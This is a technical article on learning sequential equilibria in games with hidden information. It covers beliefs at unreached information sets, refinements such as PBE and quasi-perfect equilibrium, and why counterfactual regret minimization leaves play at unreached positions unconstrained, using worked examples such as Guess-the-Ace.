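# Learning sequential equilibria in games with hidden information: no-regret dynamics, reinforcement learning and beliefs at unreached positions

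## Games with hidden information and what a sequential equilibrium requires

Sequential equilibrium is a concept from game theory for games in which players move in turn and do not see everything that has happened, such as poker, or a sale in which only the seller knows the quality of the goods. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by departing alone. A sequential equilibrium must pass this test at every point where a player might have to decide, including points that are never reached if everyone follows their strategy, and it must include beliefs that justify the players' choices at those points. *Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) introduced the concept in the spirit of Reinhard Selten's earlier work on equilibria that survive small mistakes.

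Computer programs can find approximate equilibria of games with hidden information by playing against themselves many times and adjusting their strategies. The guarantees for these methods mostly cover the positions that play reaches, so a program can learn an equilibrium and still play badly after an opponent does something unexpected. This is possible largely because of how equilibrium is defined.

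### Trees, information sets and strategies

An extensive-form game represents moves made in sequence as a tree. Play starts at the root, and each branching point is a position where either a player or chance moves. Chance moves, such as card shuffles, follow fixed probabilities. Each end of the tree gives a payoff for every player. Hidden information is represented by information sets, which are groups of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. A poker player who holds a king and faces a bet is at one information set, which contains one position for each hand the opponent might hold. The same actions must be available at every position in the set, since otherwise the player could use them to tell the positions apart.

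Nearly all the theory assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Computational Extensive-Form Games*, define it using each player's record at a position, which consists of the actions the player has taken and the information sets the player has passed through. A game has perfect recall if, at every position in an information set, the player who moves there has the same record.

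A behaviour strategy gives a player a probability distribution over actions at each of that player's information sets. A strategy profile, written σ, consists of one such strategy per player. The profile and the chance moves together determine the reach probability of every position h, the probability that play arrives there, and this number splits into one factor for chance and one for each player:

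r(h) = r₀(h) · r₁(h) · r₂(h)

If a deal has probability 1/6, player 1 then always checks, and player 2 bluffs with probability 1/3, the position after the bluff has reach probability 1/6 × 1 × 1/3 = 1/18. A player's expected payoff is the sum of the payoffs at the ends of the tree, each weighted by the reach probability of that end.

A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise their expected payoff by switching to another strategy while the others keep theirs. It is an ε-Nash equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by switching. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player wins what the other loses, each player gets the same expected payoff in every Nash equilibrium. This payoff is the value of the game to that player, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least that much against any opponent. The exploitability of a strategy is the amount by which a best-responding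 opponent's expected payoff exceeds the value of the game to that opponent, and it is zero for an equilibrium strategy.

### A bad guess with zero exploitability

Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, devised a small zero-sum game, Guess-the-Ace, that shows what these measures miss. A dealer shuffles a standard deck and leaves it face down. Player 1 can either quit, which ends the game with no payment, or offer player 2 $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card is the ace of spades. A wrong guess costs player 2 nothing.

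Player 1 should quit, since any answer has some chance of being right. Player 2 then never moves, so player 2's strategy doesn't affect anyone's expected payoff, and "ace" and "not the ace" are both Nash equilibrium strategies with exploitability zero. If player 1 does make the offer, "not the ace" is worth 51/52 of $1,000, about $981, and "ace" is worth about $19.

This happens in practice. When Miltersen and Sørensen ran the game through Gambit, a standard software package for game theory, its linear-programming solver returned the equilibrium in which player 2 guesses the ace with probability 1. Other researchers had found the same fault in larger games, including Alex Selby, in a simplified version of Texas hold'em. A strategy chosen only to secure the value of the game can give back what it gains from an opponent's mistake.

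Approximate equilibria have the same problem even when play occasionally reaches the information set. Suppose player 1 makes the offer once in a thousand games and player 2 always guesses the ace. Changing the guess would gain player 2 about $961.54 in expectation when the offer is made, but only about 96 cents per game on average. Player 1 could save about 2 cents per game by always quitting. The profile is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε below one dollar, although player 2 forgoes nearly all of the prize in expectation whenever player 1 makes the offer.

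### Beliefs, and what Bayes' rule leaves open

To judge player 2's guess one has to ask what it is worth given that the offer has come. At an information set with several positions the answer depends on how likely each position is. Kreps and Wilson therefore took as their candidate solution an assessment, a pair (σ, μ) in which σ is a strategy profile and μ a belief system that gives a probability to each position inside every information set. The strategies describe what will happen from any position onwards, and the beliefs describe how play may have got there. Under an assessment, player i's expected payoff at an information set I is

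U_i(σ, μ | I) = Σ_h μ(h) · Σ_z r(z | h, σ) · u_i(z)

Here h runs over the positions in I, z over the ends of the tree, u_i(z) is player i's payoff at z, and r(z | h, σ) is the probability that play gets from h to z under σ. The inner sum is the value of being at h, and the outer sum averages those values using the player's beliefs. An assessment is sequentially rational if, at every information set, the player who moves there has no other strategy that gives a higher U_i, holding the beliefs and the other players' strategies fixed. It is usually enough to check changes to one action at a time. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Watson, 2025) shows that this check is enough if all players update by conditional probability from one of their own information sets to the next whenever the formula applies.

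When play reaches I with positive probability, Bayes' rule sets the belief μ(h) to r(h) divided by the sum of the reach probabilities of all positions in I. Under perfect recall, the player's own past actions are the same at every position in I, so the player's own factor cancels and the belief depends only on chance and the opponents. The beliefs are therefore still determined at an information set that the player's own strategy avoids, provided the player could have reached it with positive probability by acting differently.

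If the other players' strategies never lead to an information set, every position in it has reach probability zero. Bayes' rule then gives zero divided by zero, so it doesn't restrict beliefs there. One response is to allow any belief at such information sets. Weak sequential equilibrium, due to Roger Myerson and also known as weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, requires sequential rationality at every information set but Bayes' rule only at those that play reaches. This doesn't help in Guess-the-Ace, where player 2 may still believe that an offer means the ace is certainly on top, which makes "ace" the right answer. That belief is absurd because player 1 has not seen the card either, but the definition allows it.

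Watson finds the same oddity in a simple model of persuasion. A state of the world is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and player 1, who does not know which, chooses a public test of it. Player 2 sees the result and may act, for a payoff of 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0. Player 1 always wants player 2 to act. The best test for player 1 always reports "1" in state 1 and does so half the time in state 0, so a report of "1" leaves player 2 two-thirds sure of state 1 and just willing to act. Yet in one weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, player 1 chooses a fully revealing test. If player 1 switched to the better test and it reported "1", player 2 would conclude from the switch itself that the state was 0, even though player 1 did not know the state when choosing the test.

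### Consistency

Kreps and Wilson obtained beliefs at unreached information sets by taking limits. A profile is fully mixed if it gives positive probability to every action at every information set. Play under such a profile reaches every information set with positive probability, so Bayes' rule yields exactly one belief system. An assessment (σ, μ) is consistent if there is a sequence of fully mixed profiles σ¹, σ², … with Bayes beliefs μ¹, μ², … such that the pairs (σⁿ, μⁿ) converge to (σ, μ). A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that is both consistent and sequentially rational. Every finite game with perfect recall has at least one. In a two-player zero-sum game, its strategies still have exploitability zero, so requiring a sequential equilibrium does not lower a player's payoff against a perfect opponent.

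In Guess-the-Ace, consistency requires Player 2 to believe that the ace is on top with probability 1/52. Player 1 cannot see the card and so must make the offer with the same probability pₙ whether or not the ace is on top. Player 2's belief in the ace is therefore (1/52)pₙ divided by (1/52)pₙ + (51/52)pₙ, which is 1/52 for every n, however fast pₙ shrinks, and also in the limit. Player 2 must answer "not the ace", and the game has a unique sequential equilibrium.

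In a second example game, player 1 chooses Out, L or R. Out ends the game and always gives player 1 a higher payoff than L or R. Otherwise player 2 learns only that player 1 did not choose Out, and picks l or r. Player 2 gets 1 for l after L, 0.9 for r after R, and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium player 1 chooses Out, so play never reaches player 2's information set, which contains the positions "after L" and "after R".

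Here any belief is consistent. For q strictly between 0 and 1, let player 1 choose L with probability q/n, R with probability (1 − q)/n, and Out otherwise. These strategies converge to Out, and Bayes' rule gives the position after L probability q for every n. For q = 1, let L have probability 1/n and R have probability 1/n². The belief in L is then n/(n + 1), which tends to 1. Swapping the two probabilities gives q = 0. Consistency restricts the belief only through the ratio of two vanishing probabilities, and that ratio can take any value.

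Player 2 expects q from l and 0.9(1 − q) from r, so l is optimal when q is at least 9/19, about 0.47, and r is optimal when q is at most 9/19. Every strategy of player 2 thus belongs to some sequential equilibrium. An assessment still fails if player 2's strategy is not optimal given the belief. With q = 0.2, for example, player 2 expects 0.2 from l and 0.72 from r, so an assessment that pairs this belief with l is not sequentially rational.

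Between these extremes, consistency can leave part of a belief open and pin down the rest. Bonanno (2010), in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I*, gives a three-player example. Player 1 chooses a, b or c, and c ends the game. After b, player 2 chooses d or e. Player 3 then chooses f or g without knowing whether play has come through a, through b and d, or through b and e. The payoffs are:

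| Path | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a, f | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a, g | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| b, d, f | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b, d, g | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b, e, f | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b, e, g | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The profile (c, d, f) is a Nash equilibrium because, given f, player 1 would get 0 from a or b and does better with c, and players 2 and 3 never move. But f is a sensible plan for player 3 only if player 3 gives the position after b and e a probability of at least one half, since f beats g only there. Under the profile, player 2 would play d, not e.

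If the players tremble, so that player 1 chooses a and b with small probabilities α and β and player 2 chooses e with small probability δ, then player 3 assigns probability βδ/(α + β) to the position after b and e. This is at most δ, so it goes to zero however α compares with β. As in the Out/L/R game, player 3 can divide probability between a and b in any way, but the position after b and e must get probability zero because player 2's strategy is not to choose e. Player 3 should then play g, player 1 should choose a, and all three get 2. No sequential equilibrium of this game has player 1 choosing c.

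Kreps and Wilson conceded that the limit construction was not completely intuitive, and they suggested an interpretation. At each unreached information set, the player drops the original conjecture, adopts another strategy profile that would lead there, and applies Bayes' rule to that profile. Beliefs with this property are called "structurally consistent". *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987) showed that this interpretation is wrong, because consistent beliefs need not come from any single alternative profile. It also gave a game in which every sequential equilibrium violates structural consistency.

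An equivalent definition, which Halpern and colleagues restate from Kreps and Wilson's original article, does not use beliefs. A profile σ belongs to a sequential equilibrium exactly when there are fully mixed profiles σⁿ converging to σ, and numbers δₙ converging to 0, such that at every information set the mover's strategy in σⁿ is within δₙ of a best reply to the others, *given that play has reached that information set*. A sequence of ε-Nash equilibria need not meet this last condition, because ε-Nash equilibrium limits only the overall shortfall. In the thousand-game version of Guess-the-Ace, the overall shortfall was under a dollar but the shortfall given the offer was $961.54, and making offers rarer shrinks only the first number. This definition is more convenient for studying learning, since a learning program produces a sequence of strategies and need not keep any beliefs. But it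 requires only that some suitable sequence exist, and the sequence a program generates may not be suitable.

### How the concepts are ordered

Every sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, and several concepts called perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE) lie between the two. All of them require sequential rationality, but they differ in how much they restrict beliefs at unreached information sets. As Watson complains, applied work often requires Bayes' rule "where applicable" without saying what that covers. The two bad equilibria above show how much the choice of restriction matters.

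| Concept | Beliefs at unreached information sets | Guessing the ace | (c, d, f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | none needed | allowed | allowed |
| Weak PBE | arbitrary | allowed | allowed |
| Bonanno's PBE | must fit one ranking of positions by plausibility | allowed | excluded |
| Watson's plain PBE | a surprise about one move leaves beliefs about independent moves alone | excluded | excluded |
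| Sequential equilibrium | limits of Bayes beliefs | excluded | excluded |

Bonanno's condition, AGM-consistency, is named after a theory of belief revision. It allows the foolish guess because an offer may rank as less surprising when the ace is on top, even though player 1 cannot see the card. Weak PBE also fails to guarantee subgame perfection, the older requirement that strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every self-contained part of the tree. Bonanno's version does guarantee it, but subgame perfection does not rule out the foolish guess in Guess-the-Ace, because the game has no self-contained parts smaller than itself.

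Extensive-form perfect equilibrium (EFPE), which Selten introduced, and quasi-perfect equilibrium (QPE), which Eric van Damme introduced, are stricter than sequential equilibrium. Both assume that players take every action at every information set with at least a small probability, as if by mistake. These probabilities are called trembles, and both concepts take the limit of the equilibria as the trembles go to zero. In an EFPE, players take into account the mistakes that anyone may make later, including themselves. In a QPE, they take into account the others' future mistakes but not their own. Every EFPE and every QPE, together with suitable beliefs, forms a sequential equilibrium.

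The stricter concepts matter because a sequential equilibrium only has to exploit mistakes that an opponent has already made, not ones the opponent might still make. Miltersen and Sørensen give an example from a three-card poker game that allows one raise. Player 1 holds the ace, the highest card, and checks. Player 2 bluffs by betting with a queen, and player 1 calls instead of raising. Raising could never do worse than calling and would win more if player 2 foolishly called the raise, so calling is weakly dominated. Calling is still part of a sequential equilibrium, because a sensible opponent would fold to the raise and player 1 would gain nothing by it. A QPE never uses a weakly dominated strategy, so it rules out the call.

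An EFPE can prescribe a weakly dominated strategy. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, describe a game in which player 1 can either keep the move or hand it to player 2, and whoever moves next chooses between a payoff of 1 for each player and 0 for each. Keeping the move and choosing 1 weakly dominates handing it over. But if player 1 is more likely to tremble (choose by mistake) at the next move than player 2 is, handing it over is safer, and an EFPE can prescribe it.

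This kind of caution looks reasonable in some games. In Miltersen and Sørensen's one-player game Safe-or-risky, the player either takes a payoff of 0 at once or moves to a second choice between 0 and −1,000. The only EFPE takes the 0 immediately. A QPE may go on to the second choice, because it assumes the player will not pick −1,000 by mistake. Most later writers still prefer QPE. Farina (2024), in *Sequential irrationality and perfect equilibria*, cites Jean-François Mertens, who thought QPE far superior to EFPE and constructed a non-zero-sum game in which every EFPE uses a dominated strategy.

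These distinctions disappear for most choices of payoffs on a given game tree. Pimienta and Shen prove that quasi-perfect and sequential equilibria coincide in generic games, and Lawrence Blume and William Zame had earlier proved the same for EFPE. The exceptions are games with many exact ties, which are common in card games, and the three-card poker game is one of these exceptions.

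## Counterfactual regret minimization and its silence about unreached positions

Linear programming, the method that produced the foolish guess in Guess-the-Ace, puts a whole game into one optimization problem. This is impractical for very large games such as two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and nearly 10¹⁸ game states. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which uses repeated play instead. Two simulated players play each other many times, and after each round they adjust their strategies separately at every information set. In a two-player zero-sum game, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. The programs that have beaten professional poker players use CFR or its variants.

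### Regret matching at a single decision

At each information set, CFR uses a simple learning rule, usually regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. Consider a player who faces the same choice in every round t. The player picks a probability distribution pₜ over the actions in a set A and then learns what each action would have paid, uₜ(a). The regret for action a in that round is its payoff minus the expected payoff of the player's own distribution:

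gₜ(a) = uₜ(a) − Σ_b pₜ(b) · uₜ(b)

The player keeps a running total Rₜ(a) of these regrets and, in the next round, gives each action a probability proportional to the positive part of its total:

pₜ₊₁(a) = max(Rₜ(a), 0) / Σ_b max(Rₜ(b), 0)

If the totals for three actions are 3, 1 and −2, the next probabilities are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. If no total is positive, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Zinkevich and colleagues then use equal probabilities, while Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, allows any distribution, here and in the first round.

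The rule works because of a geometric fact. The regrets of a round average to zero under pₜ, and pₜ is proportional to the positive parts of the old totals. The vector of new regrets is therefore at right angles to the vector of positive totals. By Pythagoras' theorem, adding the new regrets increases the squared length of that vector by at most their own squared length, and cutting negative totals off at zero can only shorten it. After T rounds,

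Σ_a max(R_T(a), 0)² ≤ Σₜ Σ_a gₜ(a)²

Let D be the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. No single regret is larger than D, so the right-hand side is at most T·|A|·D², and no total regret exceeds D√(|A|·T). The average regret per round is therefore at most D√(|A|/T). With two actions and D = 1, this bound is 0.1 after 200 rounds and 0.01 after 20,000. It holds for any sequence of payoffs, even one that an adversary picks.

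### From vanishing regret to equilibrium

A player's external regret is how much more the player would have earned by playing the best single fixed strategy in all past rounds. Suppose that after T rounds of a two-player zero-sum game the players' external regrets per round are ε₁ and ε₂. Let σ̄₁ and σ̄₂ be their average strategies. Expected payoffs are linear in each player's strategy, so a fixed strategy of player 1 earns the same per round against the sequence of player 2's strategies as it earns against σ̄₂. The regrets are therefore

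ε₁ = (best payoff against σ̄₂) − (player 1's actual average payoff)

ε₂ = (best payoff against σ̄₁) − (player 2's actual average payoff)

The two players' actual payoffs sum to zero, so they cancel when the two lines are added, leaving ε₁ + ε₂ as the sum of the two best-reply payoffs. The payoffs of the average profile also sum to zero, so ε₁ + ε₂ equals the total the players could gain by each deviating alone from that profile. Neither gain can be negative, so neither exceeds ε₁ + ε₂. The average profile is therefore an (ε₁ + ε₂)-Nash equilibrium, which is how Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2017) state the theorem in *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games*. The theorem doesn't cover the strategies of individual rounds, which may never settle.

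### Counterfactual values

In principle one could run regret matching on whole plans for the game, with each plan as one action. But a player with two actions at each of 30 information sets already has more than a billion plans. CFR runs a separate copy of regret matching at each information set, so its memory needs grow only with the number of information sets and actions. Each copy needs a payoff for every action, and CFR uses the action's counterfactual value. For player i, information set I and action a, it is

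v_i(I, a) = Σ_h r₋ᵢ(h) · Σ_z r(z | ha, σ) · u_i(z)

As before, h runs over the positions in I and z over the ends of the tree, and ha is the position that follows when the player takes a at h. The weight r₋ᵢ(h) is the probability of reaching h, leaving out player i's own action probabilities. Suppose a deal has probability 1/6, player 1 checks, and player 2 then bluffs with probability 1/3. For player 1, the position after the bluff has weight 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18, however rarely player 1 checks.

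Write r₋ᵢ(I) for the sum of these weights over all positions in I. It is the probability that play would arrive at I if player i did everything possible to get there. Since the player's own factor cancels out of Bayes' rule, dividing r₋ᵢ(h) by r₋ᵢ(I) gives the Bayes belief in h. It follows that

v_i(I, a) = r₋ᵢ(I) × (expected payoff of a at I, given arrival and the Bayes beliefs)

Counterfactual regret is the regret a player would have on arriving at an information set, multiplied by the probability of arriving. Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play*, note that when this probability is positive, counterfactual regret differs from the test in sequential rationality only by that constant factor.

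A one-player game by Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges shows why counterfactual regret leaves out the player's own reach probability. The player chooses In or Out, and after In chooses again between In and Out. Choosing In twice gives a payoff of 1, and everything else gives 0. Suppose the player starts with Out at both information sets. Changing only the first choice gains nothing, because Out follows. At the second information set In is better by 1, but the player never gets there. If regrets were weighted by the player's own reach probability, both would be zero and the player could keep choosing Out forever. Counterfactual regret gives the second information set its full weight, so in round 2 the player would choose In there. This makes In worth 1 at the first information set, and from round 3 on the player chooses In both times.

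### Adding up the local regrets

The central theorem of Zinkevich and colleagues is that a player's external regret is at most the sum, over the player's information sets, of the positive parts of the local counterfactual regrets. So if the local learner at every information set has low regret, the player has low regret in the whole game.

The proof works upwards from the end of the tree. The full regret at I is the most a player could have gained by using a different fixed strategy at I and everywhere after it, summed over all rounds with weights r₋ᵢ(I). This change can be split into two steps. Taking a different action at I and then playing on as before gains at most the local regret at I. Changing the strategy at the player's next information sets gains at most the full regrets there. The full regret at I is therefore at most its local regret plus the positive full regrets one step later.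 Applying the same inequality to those later regrets, and so on to the end of the tree, leaves only local regrets. Under perfect recall, two different choices by the player never lead to the same later information set, so each local regret enters the sum only once.

With regret matching at every information set, the average external regret is at most D·n·√|A|/√T, where n is the number of the player's information sets and |A| is the largest number of actions at any of them. A much smaller bound holds in poker, because every bet is public. For any sequence of bets, the player has one information set for each possible group of cards, and the probabilities that chance gives to these groups add up to 1. Zinkevich and colleagues show that the bound therefore does not depend on the number of card groups.

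### Averaging by reach

The equilibrium theorem is about the average strategy, and averaging the probabilities at each information set separately gives the wrong result. Suppose the In-or-Out player chooses Out twice in one round and In twice in the next, for an average payoff of 1/2. A plain average chooses In with probability 1/2 at both information sets and earns only 1/4. CFR therefore weights each round by the player's own reach probability for the information set:

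σ̄ᵢ(I, a) = Σₜ rᵢ(I, t) · σₜ(I, a) / Σₜ rᵢ(I, t)

The first round now has weight zero at the second information set, so the average strategy always chooses In there and earns 1/2. In general, this average reaches each end of the tree with the same probability as picking one past round at random and playing that round's strategy. The equilibrium proof relies on this property.

To test CFR, Zinkevich and colleagues grouped similar hands in limit hold'em, which left about 1.65 trillion game states and 57 million information sets. Updating every information set in each round would have been too slow, so they drew one sequence of card groups at random per round and updated only the 6,378 information sets that fitted it. After two billion rounds, which took less than 14 days on four processors, a perfect opponent could win 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand from the average strategy. A player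 who always folds loses 750 thousandths. They calculated the 2.2 within the simplified game, so it doesn't limit what an opponent could win in full hold'em.

### Faster variants

Most later versions of CFR change how it accumulates regret. CFR+, by Oskari Tammelin, resets negative totals to zero after every round and gives later rounds more weight in the average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts its error in practice at about 1/T, compared with 1/√T for plain CFR. Discounted CFR, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, shrinks old totals so that early mistakes matter less. Predictive CFR+ adds a guess about the next round's regret, usually based on the round just played, and *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) still rates it the best performer in most applications. But the predictive rule can slow to 1/√T even in a game with three actions per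 player. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, fixed this with a variant that guarantees a rate of 1/T, needs no tuning and does as well or better on benchmark games. In extensive-form games, the guarantee requires an equilibrium in which no player's own strategy rules out any of that player's information sets. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) analyses the strategies of individual rounds for a similar rule, but only in games with a single simultaneous move. At Google DeepMind, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite the update rules of CFR+ and kept the versions that scored well on four training games. The result, VAD-CFR, had the lowest exploitability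 on 15 of 18 games. These rankings are based on exploitability, which counts bad play at an unreached information set only if the opponent can profit by steering play there. The foolish guess in Guess-the-Ace does not raise exploitability because player 1 gains nothing by making the offer.

### Information sets that the others never lead to

If chance and the other players never lead to I, the weight r₋ᵢ(I) is zero in every round. All counterfactual values and regrets at I are then zero, whatever the player does there, so the strategy at I depends only on its starting value and on the convention used when no total regret is positive.

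Guess-the-Ace can be worked out by hand, with payoffs in thousands of dollars. Suppose player 1 initially makes the offer half the time and player 2 guesses "ace" half the time. An offer then costs player 1 an expected 1/2, and quitting costs nothing. Player 2's information set has weight 1/2, the probability of an offer, so "ace" is worth 1/2 × 1/52 = 1/104 and "not the ace" is worth 51/104.

| Action | Counterfactual value | Regret after round 1 | Probability in round 2 |
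|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: quit | 0 | +1/4 | 1 |
| Player 1: offer | −1/2 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Player 2: "ace" | 1/104 | −25/104 | 0 |
| Player 2: "not the ace" | 51/104 | +25/104 | 1 |

Player 2 learns the right guess in one round. From round 2 on, player 1 always quits, so player 2's regrets stop changing and player 2 keeps the right guess. After T rounds, player 1's average strategy makes the offer with probability 1/(2T), and player 2's guesses "not the ace" with probability 1 − 1/(2T). A perfect opponent could win about 0.49/T from player 1's average strategy, which is 49 cents per game after 1,000 rounds, and nothing extra from player 2's.

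Now let player 1 start by quitting for certain, which Gibson's version of the rule permits. Player 2's information set has weight zero, so both of player 2's regrets are zero. Player 1's regrets are 0 for quitting and −1/2 for the offer, so neither player has a positive total. If players with no positive regret keep their previous strategies, player 1 quits in every round and player 2 stays at 50/50 forever. Exploitability is zero from the first round, but if an offer did come, player 2 would get $500 on average instead of about $981.

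This outcome depends on small details of the set-up. Under the convention of Zinkevich and colleagues, player 1 would return to equal probabilities in round 2 and make the offer half the time, and player 2 would learn the right guess one round late. Player 2 also learns the right guess if player 1 begins by making the offer with any positive probability q, however small. Player 2's regret for "not the ace" is then 25q/52, and because regret matching depends only on the proportions of positive regrets, any positive total is enough to move player 2 to the right guess. Both outcomes satisfy the CFR theorem equally well, so a user can't predict from it which guess to expect.

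### Information sets that the player avoids

When only the player's own strategy keeps play away from I, counterfactual regrets still build up there, as in the In-or-Out game, and the current strategy at I improves. The average strategy at I may not improve, because it weights each round by the player's own reach probability.

In Safe-or-risky, suppose the player starts with equal probabilities at both the first choice (take 0 or go on) and the second (0 or −1,000). Going on is worth −500 in round 1, so from round 2 the player takes the 0 at once. The player also learns to choose 0 at the second choice from round 2 on, but the average strategy there gives weight only to round 1, the only round in which the player goes on with positive probability. The average strategy at the second choice therefore still picks −1,000 half the time, however long the program runs. After T rounds, the average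 strategy goes on with probability 1/(2T), so the expected loss is only 250/T per game and vanishes as T grows.

Using the latest strategy instead of the average would fix this game, but the equilibrium theorem doesn't cover the latest strategy. Leaving early rounds out of the average, as some fast variants do, makes the problem worse. VAD-CFR leaves out the first 500 rounds, and Li and colleagues found this to be its most important feature for low exploitability on games outside the training set. Under that rule, the second choice in Safe-or-risky would get no weight, so the average there would be zero divided by zero.

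### How much arrival is enough

For positions that play does sometimes reach, the proof of regret matching yields a more useful bound. Let wₜ be the weight r₋ᵢ(I) in round t. A counterfactual regret at I in round t is wₜ times a difference between two payoffs, so it is no larger than D·wₜ. Putting this into the sum of squares gives

Σ_a max(R_T(a), 0)² ≤ |A| · D² · Σₜ wₜ² ≤ |A| · D² · S, where S = Σₜ wₜ

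The second step uses the fact that wₜ is a probability, so that its square is no larger than wₜ itself. S is the summed reach of I by chance and the other players over all rounds. No regret total at I exceeds D√(|A|·S). To get the average regret given arrival, in which each round counts in proportion to wₜ, divide by S:

average local regret given arrival at I ≤ D√(|A|/S)

S replaces the number of rounds in the bound. A learner at I improves as if it had played S rounds there, and even a billion rounds of the whole game don't help if S stays small. Regret given arrival can never exceed D, so the bound is informative only once S exceeds the number of actions. The table shows the bound for two actions and D = 1, at four rates at which the others' probability of leading to I might shrink.

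| Weight of I in round t | Bound after 1,000 rounds | Bound after 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 in every round | 0.45 | 0.014 |
| 1/√t | 0.18 | 0.032 |
| 1/t | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 1/t² | no information | no information |

The bound never becomes useful in the last row, where S never exceeds about 1.64, or in the first run of Guess-the-Ace, where S stays at 1/2. Player 2 still learned the right guess in that run because the first round happened to favor it. S grows in proportion to T if every player must take every action with at least a fixed small probability, as in the perturbed games that Farina and colleagues study.

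A small zero-sum game shows how a finite S can lock in a bad choice. Player 1 can quit, for a payoff of 0, or make an offer. Player 2 answers an offer either by taking a sure 0.4 from player 1 or by passing, after which player 1 chooses between paying 1 and paying nothing. Player 1 should pay nothing, so player 2 should take the 0.4. But with equal probabilities in round 1, passing is worth 0.5 to player 2, whose regret for passing is then positive. In round 2 player 1 learns to quit, and also to pay nothing after a pass. Player 1 never makes another offer, and player 2 keeps planning to pass, which is now worth 0. The latest strategies are therefore suboptimal at player 2's information set. The average strategies are suboptimal at player 1's second information set, where only round 1 has weight and player 1 still pays 1 half the time. Exploitability goes to zero in both cases.

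The bound also extends from a single action to everything a player does from I onwards. The full regret at I is at most the sum of the positive local regrets at I and at the player's later information sets. No later set can have a larger summed reach than I, so with m sets in total, including I, the average full regret given arrival is at most m·D√(|A|/S), where |A| is the largest number of actions at any of these sets.

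### Regret along the history of play

Even where S grows without limit, the bound applies to the sequence of strategies the players used over the rounds. Sequential rationality is a condition on a single profile, and the natural candidate is the average profile. One step in the argument from the bound to the sequential rationality of that profile fails.

Regret at I is the difference between the best payoff a fixed strategy could have earned from I onwards and the payoff the player did earn there. In a two-player game, the best fixed payoff is the same against the opponent's average strategy as it was on average against the sequence of strategies the opponent played. This is because reach-weighted averaging keeps the opponent's probability of playing towards each end of the tree equal to its average over the rounds. The Bayes beliefs at I match for the same reason.

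The second quantity doesn't carry over. In Safe-or-risky, the player's average regret at the second choice goes to zero because the player picked 0 there in every round after the first, but the averaged strategy still puts probability one half on −1,000. This happens because regret weights each round by how likely chance and the other players are to lead to I, while the averaged strategy weights it by how likely the player is to do so.

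They can also disagree in a second way, even if the player's own weights are equal in all rounds. Suppose at I player 1 wins 3 if both players choose heads, 1 if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. If both choose heads in odd rounds and tails in even rounds, player 1 earns 2 per round on average. The best fixed choice, heads, would have earned 1.5, so player 1 has no regret. But both average strategies are 50/50, and player 1 earns only 1 when they are played against each other. Switching to heads would raise this to 1.5, so player 1's average strategy is not a best reply.

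This pattern couldn't last at the start of a game, because player 2 would lose 2 per round when always choosing tails would lose only 0.5, so player 2's regret would be large. Deeper in the tree, player 2's regret weights each round by the probability that chance and player 1 lead to the position. If player 1 goes there so rarely that these probabilities have a finite sum over all rounds, player 2's losses add little to player 2's regret, while player 1's gains count in full. The payoffs that cancel in the equilibrium proof have different weights here, so they don't cancel.

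CFR guarantees that a player's regret, weighted by how often the other players led to the information set, vanishes at every information set over the history of play. Morrill and colleagues call this property observable sequential rationality. It places no constraint on behaviour at information sets that the other players never lead to. *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this judgement in hindsight with choosing the best action in advance given one's beliefs, which a sequential equilibrium requires.

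## When the limit of a learning process is a sequential equilibrium

A sequential equilibrium is a single assessment, while a learning program produces a long sequence of strategy profiles. CFR bounds the regret players accumulate over the sequence, but this does not make any one profile sequentially rational. Another approach is to ask what the sequence converges to, and which properties of its profiles make that limit a sequential equilibrium. Two properties are enough, and a program can ensure one of them with almost no extra work.

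### The limit-point argument

The conditional regret at an information set I is the most that the player who moves there, player i, could gain by changing strategy, given that play has arrived and given the beliefs:

ρ_I(σ, μ) = max over σ′ᵢ of U_i(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ, μ | I) − U_i(σ, μ | I)

Here σ₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies. An assessment is sequentially rational exactly when ρ_I is zero at every information set.

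In a finite game with perfect recall, let σ¹, σ², … be fully mixed profiles with Bayes beliefs μ¹, μ², …. If the pairs (σⁿ, μⁿ) converge to (σ, μ) and ρ_I(σⁿ, μⁿ) goes to zero at every information set I, then (σ, μ) is a sequential equilibrium.

The limit is consistent because consistency is defined as being a limit of this kind. U_i is a finite sum of payoffs multiplied by probabilities, so it varies continuously with the strategies and beliefs. ρ_I takes a maximum over all strategies of player i, a closed and bounded set that is the same for every n, so ρ_I is continuous too. Its value at the limit is therefore the limit of its values along the sequence, which is zero, so the limit is also rational.

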